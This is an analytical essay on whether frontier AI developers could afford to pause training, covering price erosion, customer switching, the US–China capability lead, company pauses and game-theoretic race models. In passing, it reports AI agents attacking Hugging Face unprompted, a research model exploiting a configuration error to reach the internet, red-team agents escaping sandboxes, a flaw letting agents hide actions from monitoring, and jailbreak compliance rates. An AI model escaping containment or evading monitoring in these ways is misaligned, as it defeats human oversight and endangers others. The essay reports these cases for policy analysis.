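Suppose a closed model sells for $10 and costs its developer $1.50 to serve, the best open model sells for $2, and the closed model's developer stops training. The closed model's $8 premium then shrinks in proportion to its remaining lead in capability. An open model that starts seven months behind would catch up in seven months if it improved as fast as the frontier did before the pause, or in 14 months at half that pace.

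| Months since training stopped | Price if the open model arrives after 7 months | Margin | Price if it arrives after 14 months | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $8.50 | $10 | $8.50 |
| 3.5 | $6 | $4.50 | $8 | $6.50 |
| 7 | $2 | $0.50 | $6 | $4.50 |
| 14 | $2 | $0.50 | $2 | $0.50 |

If the company sold the same number of tokens every month, over the 14 months it would earn 29% in the first case, and 53% in the second, of what it would have earned at a constant margin of $8.50. In both cases the loss starts immediately, long before the open model catches up.

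Real premiums would shrink less evenly. A customer who needs routine answers may switch as soon as the open model is good enough, while one who needs the hardest problems solved may pay nearly the full premium until the end. The developer could also cut its price early and sell more tokens.

### How fast prices fall

Past prices give some idea of what a frozen model would be worth. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. Researchers at MIT FutureTech later found a slower fall, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, for models near the frontier. They compared the cost of running whole benchmarks instead of the price per token. That is the better measure here because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer.

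At the MIT rate, the capability that costs $10 today would cost $2.60 to $3.90 after 7 months and $0.70 to $1.50 after 14. The illustrative price of $2 is therefore reasonable for 7 months and probably too high for 14. But the past decline includes the leaders' own price cuts and smaller models, so prices might fall more slowly if all of them stopped training.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports more recent data from Ramp, in which the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 21% in one month, October. Prices would fall about 17-fold if that continued for a year, but one month is too short a period to extrapolate from. The average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no developer changes its prices.

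### How quickly customers switch

Customers switch to new models within weeks when those models are a better bargain. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in late July at a lower price than Fable 5. Opus 5 soon overtook Fable in business spending, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026). Older models keep some customers. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of business spending on Anthropic's models and the older Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, as Willison (2026) noted from Ramp's data.

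Business customers can also switch AI companies quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reports that Anthropic quadrupled the share of businesses paying for its models in a year and passed OpenAI in April 2026. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, concluded that newcomers in this market "can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months". If he is right, a paused AI developer would get little of the protection that customer loyalty gives older kinds of software companies.

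Anthropic's own retention figure looks much better. Customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even counting those who left or cut back. But Anthropic released several better models during that year, so the figure is weak evidence of how many customers would stay if the company released none.

Ramp concludes that Fable 5 reached an upper limit on what businesses will pay for better performance. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, at half the price, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens.

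A company that paused would give up less revenue at first, because few customers are paying for the last step in capability. But it could also lose customers to a substitute that doesn't yet match its best model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes Chinese models as offering roughly 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

How much a paused company would lose depends largely on what customers use AI for. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian expects much of that work to go to cheaper, faster models. A paused company's existing model might handle that work for years, but at low prices. The leaders' more powerful model families (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) still accounted for 69.5% of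 spending, slightly more than the month before, and most of the revenue at risk comes from them.

### How much use open and Chinese models have taken

Chinese models have become popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to models from many companies. Four of its six most-used models were Chinese in April 2026, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. By July, Chinese open-weight models held the first six places and seven of the top ten, which AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* calls "a price story, not a capability story". *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on the marketplace within a year of their first release.

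These rankings exaggerate how much business the American leaders have lost. They count tokens, and a developer charging $2 per million tokens has to sell five times as many as one charging $10 to bring in the same revenue. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, whereas large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. However, the rankings understate the use of open models because they leave out companies that run them on their own hardware.

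Ramp's data on companies' payments show a much smaller shift. In July, 6.1% of businesses that used AI paid for platforms that serve open models, up 0.2 percentage points in a month. First-time buyers were still choosing American developers, and Ramp had not yet found a meaningful effect on spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, its roughly 70,000 businesses are mostly American, and the measure counts how many companies pay a supplier rather than how much they buy.

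Losing even a few customers could hurt, because the top 1% of firms provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Many of these top firms are venture-backed technology companies with the engineers to switch models. Ramp found that the most advanced spenders were increasingly buying open models as well. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) reports that the head of the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify also adopted Chinese models.

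Two other common measures, the number and share of derivative models, reflect influence among developers better than they reflect sales. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. About 70% of derivative models there now have a Chinese base, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Someone who downloads and adapts a Qwen model pays Alibaba nothing, and might never have bought a closed model.

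### Kimi K3 and the leaders' revenue

Moonshot's release of the open model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 was a partial test of commoditization. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day, K3 had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for building web pages, becoming the first Chinese model to lead it. On broader measures, K3 was still several months behind the frontier.

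The White House reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models to protect American firms from competition, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies published a letter opposing a ban, and OpenAI signed it days later. A ban would preserve part of a paused company's price premium in the American market by removing some of the cheapest substitutes, but it would not protect the premium in other countries.

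Businesses reacted more calmly. The share of Ramp's customers that paid Anthropic rose to 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen by 35% to more than $40 billion partway through the third quarter, mainly because of GPT-5.6. The revenue figure is unaudited and comes from unnamed people familiar with the company.

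Anthropic's unaudited revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. It reached $16.8 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by Zvi, a blogger who covers AI. Growth therefore slowed sharply, from more than 100% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Zvi attributes this largely to OpenAI's newer models and to a period when Anthropic's own models compared poorly with them.

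So there is little sign that Kimi K3 took much revenue from either leader. But both kept releasing better models, which a paused company could not do. K3 also cost more than earlier Chinese open models, though less than American frontier ones, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. If followers raise their prices as they approach the frontier, a paused leader will keep more of its premium than in the example with a fixed $2 substitute.

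### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic said that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was concerned that users could bypass Fable's safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was still unavailable at the start of July, but the government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored both models.

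For a few weeks, Anthropic could not sell its best models while its competitors could sell theirs. Its revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restrictions on Fable, but then rebounded. In the card payments analysed for Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July. This is consistent with a temporary loss of customers or spending in June, though OpenAI may already have been ahead before the suspension.

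The financial damage was probably small because Fable 5 was new and customers who needed a replacement could usually use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Even after its return, Fable made up only a small share of spending on Anthropic's models in Ramp's sample, which leans towards technology companies that adopt new models early. The companies that moved to Chinese models around this time wanted to cut costs, and there is no good evidence that they moved because Fable was unavailable.

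The suspension is a weak test of a pause because Anthropic continued to train models and launched Opus 5 in late July, which gave its customers good reason to wait. In a year-long pause, all its models would age at the same time. The episode still suggests that customers tolerate a few weeks without a company's best model, and that a pause of that length would cost little in sales.

A pause could still hurt a company in other ways. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar government measures could damage its reputation with customers, partners and investors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* noted that preparing a share sale was awkward with a key product off the market.

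Investors pay for growth they expect years ahead, so they can react much more strongly than customers. In October, after Anthropic disclosed some financial details, some current and prospective investors lowered their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That drop of about $500 billion was more than seven times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A long pause could lower investors' expectations far more than those details did, and shareholders would bear the loss long before most customers had left.

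### What a paused company would save and keep

A paused company would no longer need computing power for training. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That figure includes the cost of running models for customers, so a pause would save less than the full amount.

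Much of the rest would be hard to recover quickly. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. It cannot cancel most of these deals, and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Its agreements with SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

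A paused company could use its training chips to serve more customers. This would help most if it had been turning customers away for lack of capacity. Some pacing proposals would even require companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers. But if every leader did this at once, the supply of tokens would jump and prices would probably fall. Spending is already growing slowly despite rising use. In October, businesses spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's.

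Serving costs could also keep falling during a pause. In the earlier example, halving the cost from $1.50 to $0.75 would raise the final margin from $0.50 to $1.25 if the price stayed at $2. But hosts of open models would look for the same savings, and competition would force companies to pass on to customers any savings they all found. The paused company would keep only the savings from methods that others did not have.

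Contracts, finished products and trust are harder to copy than a model's test scores. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, including over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Many of them buy complete tools such as Claude Code, not just answers from a model. A bank or hospital may also avoid Chinese models for legal or security reasons, although it can run an open Chinese model on American computers. These advantages would slow the loss of customers, but how long they would last is less certain for newer products.

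Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could survive a long period of weaker sales. Zvi nevertheless reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not use its models to build better ones. A company about to sell shares benefits from presenting its main plan as essential, but the claim suggests that Anthropic's leaders would regard an extended pause as a threat to the whole business.

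### Where the lost revenue would go

ChinaTalk expects American developers to "take a hit" if they slowed down, but argues that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese developers. One reason to agree is that when a business rents an open Chinese model from an American host, most or all of the money stays with the host. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, despite how widely their models are used. They would also struggle to serve a sudden wave of new customers because, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* points out, their limited supply of chips makes it hard to serve customers and train new models at the same time.

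Rivals would not receive all the revenue that a paused company lost to cheaper models. If a business pays $2 for what used to cost $10, it keeps the other $8 or spends it on something else. This matters a great deal to a government that fears funding its rivals' research, but very little to the paused company, which loses the same amount either way. Commoditization is therefore a stronger reason for a company to refuse a pause than for a country.

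### Pausing alone or with rivals

A company that paused alone would first lose business to the other leaders. They are only weeks or months away from matching its best model, and many customers already have accounts with them. In July, the best substitute for Fable 5 was GPT-5.6 Sol, at half the price, rather than a Chinese model. If a rival matched the $10 model in the earlier example after two months and charged $5, the paused company's margin would drop to $3.50 at once. If the company competed only with the open model, its price would take more than four months to fall to $5 in the faster case and nearly nine in the slower one.

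OpenAI gained in the third quarter of 2026 while Anthropic's models were relatively weak, which showed how quickly a company can lose ground to a rival even without pausing. A company that paused for a year while its American rivals continued could lose most of its premium before any Chinese developer caught up.

A joint pause would protect each leader from the others' new models, so only followers would gain. The leaders could still undercut one another on price, and might do so more aggressively if none had a better model to offer. But less competition over quality could help keep their prices up, which partly explains why the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

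A paused company's losses would depend heavily on which rivals joined the pause. The share of Ramp's customers that paid SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%, and Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused together, SpaceXAI, from which Anthropic has agreed to rent computing power into 2029, might be the first to take their customers.

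## What leading companies and governments have said and done about pausing

AI executives and politicians often cite China as a reason they cannot slow down. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same. This doesn't contradict the warnings about China, which concern slowdowns of many months, because the companies stopped for days or weeks.

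### The lead over China as a limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which Amodei says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

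He proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down on its own.

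The second step depends on the lead over China, since Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Bauschard quotes Amodei's reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

This limit is hard to reconcile with how much time Amodei wants. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But the American lead is about seven months, or nine with an allowance for unreleased models. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, democracies could delay by nine months at most before losing their lead. If Chinese developers slowed by half as much as American ones, the limit would double to between 14 and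 18 months. That would be enough for the lower half of Amodei's range, but it would use up the whole lead.

A larger lead would solve the problem of rivals catching up during a pause. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) calls for tighter export controls and action against distillation, which it argues could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company says a neck-and-neck race would push developers to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage.

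Anthropic cites some evidence for its concern about Chinese safety standards. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results give a leading developer some reason to worry about who reaches a capability first, although Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese rivals.

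### Domestic, open-weight and Chinese rivals

AI companies may fear being overtaken by three groups of rivals, and each fear calls for a different remedy. A company that fears other American companies can ask for a law that binds them all. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei considers such regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's essay, and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too. A company risks little by supporting a joint slowdown before anyone has written the rules, so this is weak evidence that these companies would accept strict ones.

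The American Conservative suggests that the rules would protect established companies from newcomers, who could not afford to comply. It notes that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A small company would struggle to pay anything like that, though a law could set lighter requirements for smaller developers.

Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* says leading American developers must move fast to stay slightly ahead of open-weight models, and that the government is worried about hacking as well as its lead. Anthropic stresses misuse, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. In July, Trump administration officials were reportedly pushing to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or to warn American companies against using their models. Such measures could slow the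 spread of open-weight models in the United States, but would not stop their developers from training better ones during an American pause.

Governments emphasise China, which is the hardest case for a leader because no American law binds Chinese developers. Anthropic considers what would have happened if a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos Preview first. The Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software vulnerabilities on its own, and could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic believes that a government can deploy some new military capabilities within weeks. If so, even a short Chinese lead could matter, and a Chinese model that only matched an existing American one would be less dangerous than one that came first, because American defenders would already have had time to use their own.

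### Statements from Washington

President Trump rejected a slowdown when Xi Jinping, China's president, visited Washington in September. He said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that its lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that some people put it at two years. These figures are well above most measurements. By Trump's account, the country already has the size of lead that Anthropic was asking for.

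A small lead can also be used to argue against pausing. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, who formerly oversaw AI policy for Trump, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate within that range but reaches almost the opposite view.

| Source of the claim | American lead | Conclusion |
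|---|---|---|
| Trump, in CBS News | One to two years | Do not slow down |
| Sacks, in 80,000 Hours | Six to nine months | Every month counts |
| Anthropic | At least several months, though uncertain | Extend the lead to 12–24 months |
| ChinaTalk | About nine months, including unreleased models | A slowdown need not cost the whole lead |

The size of the lead explains little of this disagreement. Under Amodei's rule, Trump's estimate of the lead would allow a slowdown of at least a year. But Trump wants to preserve the lead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is a concern with relative gains, meaning what a country gains compared with its rival. A leader with that concern might refuse even a pause that China had joined, if it helped China narrow the gap.

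Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger, according to Amodei, but he has been more open to cooperation. In a speech on 10 November, he said the US and China should have "no illusions" about their differences while working together to reduce risks, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Beijing's reaction and the US–China dialogue

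Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's essay. Global Times, a state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This was propaganda, but it had some basis, since Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" while they slow down, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy. A Chinese official could reasonably see the restrictions and the slowdown as one package and ask what China would gain from cooperating.

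The Chinese government has been more cooperative than its newspapers. By 21 September, Chinese and US officials had discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. At the summit later that week, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold regular talks. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry did not say that it would use the term itself.

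Bessent expected the dialogue to advance at the next meeting, alongside the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The two sides would share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, and would be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. On the eve of the summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

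None of these plans would limit training. An alert channel could still help with a later agreement, because officials would learn whom to call and what the other side considers serious. IFP recommends using the dialogue for the more ambitious work of preparing for verification and writing joint guidelines on managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities.

The Pacing the Frontier letter, which more than 1,300 people at frontier companies had signed by IFP's count, also asked for preparation. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. The signatories did not ask their employers to stop. They may have turned to the government because they thought no company would slow down alone, but they may also have believed that the tools for a verifiable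 slowdown did not exist yet.

### What the companies did

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company changing a commitment because of its rivals. The policy sets out the safeguards that Anthropic should have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

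OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly overtake one another within weeks, so Anthropic will rarely have a significant lead over both of the others. The condition would therefore seldom require it to pause, whatever happens in China.

But Anthropic has since slowed in smaller ways when its lead was slight. It said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and it later postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The postponement is more informative because no security incident had forced it and OpenAI and Google were free to continue.

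OpenAI has paused some training after security incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

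OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which let some agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and tightened its network restrictions before it restarted.

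OpenAI itself decided when the environment was safe enough to resume. In October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported on vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

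OpenAI's eleven-day pause was about 5% of its seven-month lead over Chinese developers, so it would have lost little ground to them even if they had all kept advancing at the frontier's previous pace. It risked losing more to Anthropic and Google, which are sometimes only weeks away, but paused anyway. Fear of domestic rivals therefore does not necessarily prevent a short pause after a serious failure.

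These cases are much weaker evidence about a long, precautionary pause. OpenAI had a specific fault to repair and could continue selling its existing models. It also had its own reasons to stop, since another escape could have led to lawsuits, stricter rules or lost customers. A pause to solve a general problem in alignment would have no obvious end date, and a company that began one could not tell investors how far behind its rivals it would fall.

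OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence, because holding back a finished model delays its sales but lets researchers continue working on its successor. OpenAI released Astra's successor in late November.

A better test would be a company that stopped for several months while a close rival kept training, or one that refused to stop after a serious incident and cited its rivals as the reason. Neither has happened publicly. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the catch-up argument. Fear of rivals has weakened promises to pause and may well prevent long pauses, but it has not prevented brief ones.

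### Other reasons for refusing

A leader can cite China as an argument while having other motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies have benefited from the story of a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published a full-page advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War" and linking to a five-point plan. Both sincere belief and commercial interest could have motivated the advertisement, and we can't tell from it which mattered more.

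Revenue can also be a motive for supporting limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in first place might like rules that keep everyone roughly where they are. Its behaviour after falling behind would reveal more about its motives, because supporting limits would then mean giving up a chance to recover.

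Others refuse to pause because they see little benefit in the extra time. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. American companies still have Chinese rivals, but he now favours slowing down because, by his account, researchers can learn much more from current models.

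Politicians also have a domestic political reason to oppose a pause. The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race", and a president who has promised to win would find it awkward to defend a slowdown. Someone who doubts the dangers of AI would reject a pause even if China had no AI industry. Offering a verified pause that applied equally to the US and China could separate these motives, because a leader who feared only being overtaken should be willing to consider it, while one who mainly doubted the risk or wanted the revenue would still refuse.

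### How large a lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead first so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. To her, American policy seems to imply that a larger lead is always better. If so, the goal of getting ahead first can postpone regulation indefinitely.

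Qian thinks people look beyond the measured gap because they fear benchmarks miss some hidden Chinese advantage. She lists six areas they bring up. Three are inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data. The other three concern its use: commercialisation, the popularity of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning how widely an economy adopts the technology.

On talent, people point to prominent researchers who returned to China, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. She puts pay at leading Chinese developers at roughly an eighth of the American level, a much wider gap than Epoch AI found for junior researchers after adjusting for living costs. Better pay and more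 computing power give researchers reasons to stay in the United States. A long pause could remove the second reason for people who want to train larger models.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of the electricity China consumes. More importantly, cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips that it lacks and needs for training. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

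The data argument is that Chinese surveillance and closed internet platforms give Chinese developers more training data. Qian answers that developers in both countries pretrain mostly on the same, largely Western, internet, where only about 1.1% of content is in Chinese. Platforms such as WeChat keep their data from outsiders, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another. Raw data also matters less now. One estimate projects that pretraining's share of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, as post-training uses a larger share. Post-training needs specialised data, and the Chinese industry that supplies it is still at an early stage.

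Qian concludes that China's supposed advantages in electricity and talent would not matter much during a slowdown. Her argument is convincing for a slowdown of months. Over several years, China could build more chip factories and train more researchers, so her conclusions would need rechecking.

Downstream advantages are more troublesome because China leads in some of them. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, proposes in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that a country leads wherever a skilled user can complete a task with its models but not with the other country's. By that definition, the United States leads in tasks that need the most capable models, and China leads in many that need a strong model running on the user's own computers without the developer's permission. A requirement that the United States lead in every area before a pause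 would therefore never be met.

The best reply to Qian is that nobody knows the gap precisely, and a mistake could be hard to reverse. Anthropic itself calls the estimates "necessarily uncertain". A cautious leader should therefore keep a margin. But a margin can have a definite size. Suppose that the measured lead is seven months, that the measurement could be wrong by three, and that the leader wants to be at least two months ahead at the end. If the follower keeps the old frontier pace, the longest acceptable pause is:

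7 − 3 − 2 = 2 months

With a lead of 12 months, the same leader could pause for seven months. Better measurement would help as much as a larger lead. If the possible error fell from three months to one, the first leader could pause for four months instead of two, without new export controls. Uncertainty therefore justifies a shorter pause or better measurement, but not a required lead that grows whenever the actual lead does.

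Many safety rules would use up only a small part of such a margin. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of compute, a rule that took up 1% of American companies' compute would shorten the lead by about a day and a half, and one that took up 10% would shorten it by about two weeks. But a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use each new model to build the next could shorten the lead by up to two or three months, depending on how much the new model would have sped up their research.

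## Whether a narrower gap makes racing worse or agreement easier

Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race with China would make developers less careful. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the closer two rivals are, the more reason both have to stop racing. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what rivals do without an agreement and the second is about which agreements they would accept.

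### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

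Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It will therefore leave the leader alone as long as s is no higher than:

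highest safety the leader can afford = Δ / e (up to a maximum of 1)

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader chose 0.6, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to none. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's highest workable safety level falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

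Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Adding teams makes disaster more likely, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

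The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, and the race ends when one of them wins. A real leader could also pause, work on safety and then resume.

### A lead as time for safety work

A lead gives a developer time to work on safety before its followers catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while its "safety range", the highest capability it can handle safely, is above the capability it has reached.

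Suppose safety research needs four months to catch up with the newest models, and followers advance as fast as the frontier did before the leader paused. A leader seven months ahead can pause for those four months and resume with a three-month lead, but a leader only two months ahead would be overtaken. If the first leader's next models again outrun safety research by four months, it can't pause that long again without being overtaken, because its lead is now only three months.

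A leader could rebuild its lead by moving faster than its followers, but *Against racing to AGI* points out that racing leaves researchers less time with the AI systems at each level of capability. A leader that races to gain time for safety therefore loses some of that time by racing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the same choice as a game between two firms. Safety research advances at a fixed speed that is slower than a firm's full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

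In one example, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the leader has just reached the limit of what is safe. It considers slowing to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently, but if the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume without its lead. In that case, the leader's expected profit is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have expected if it had raced from the start, even after counting the lower risk of disaster.

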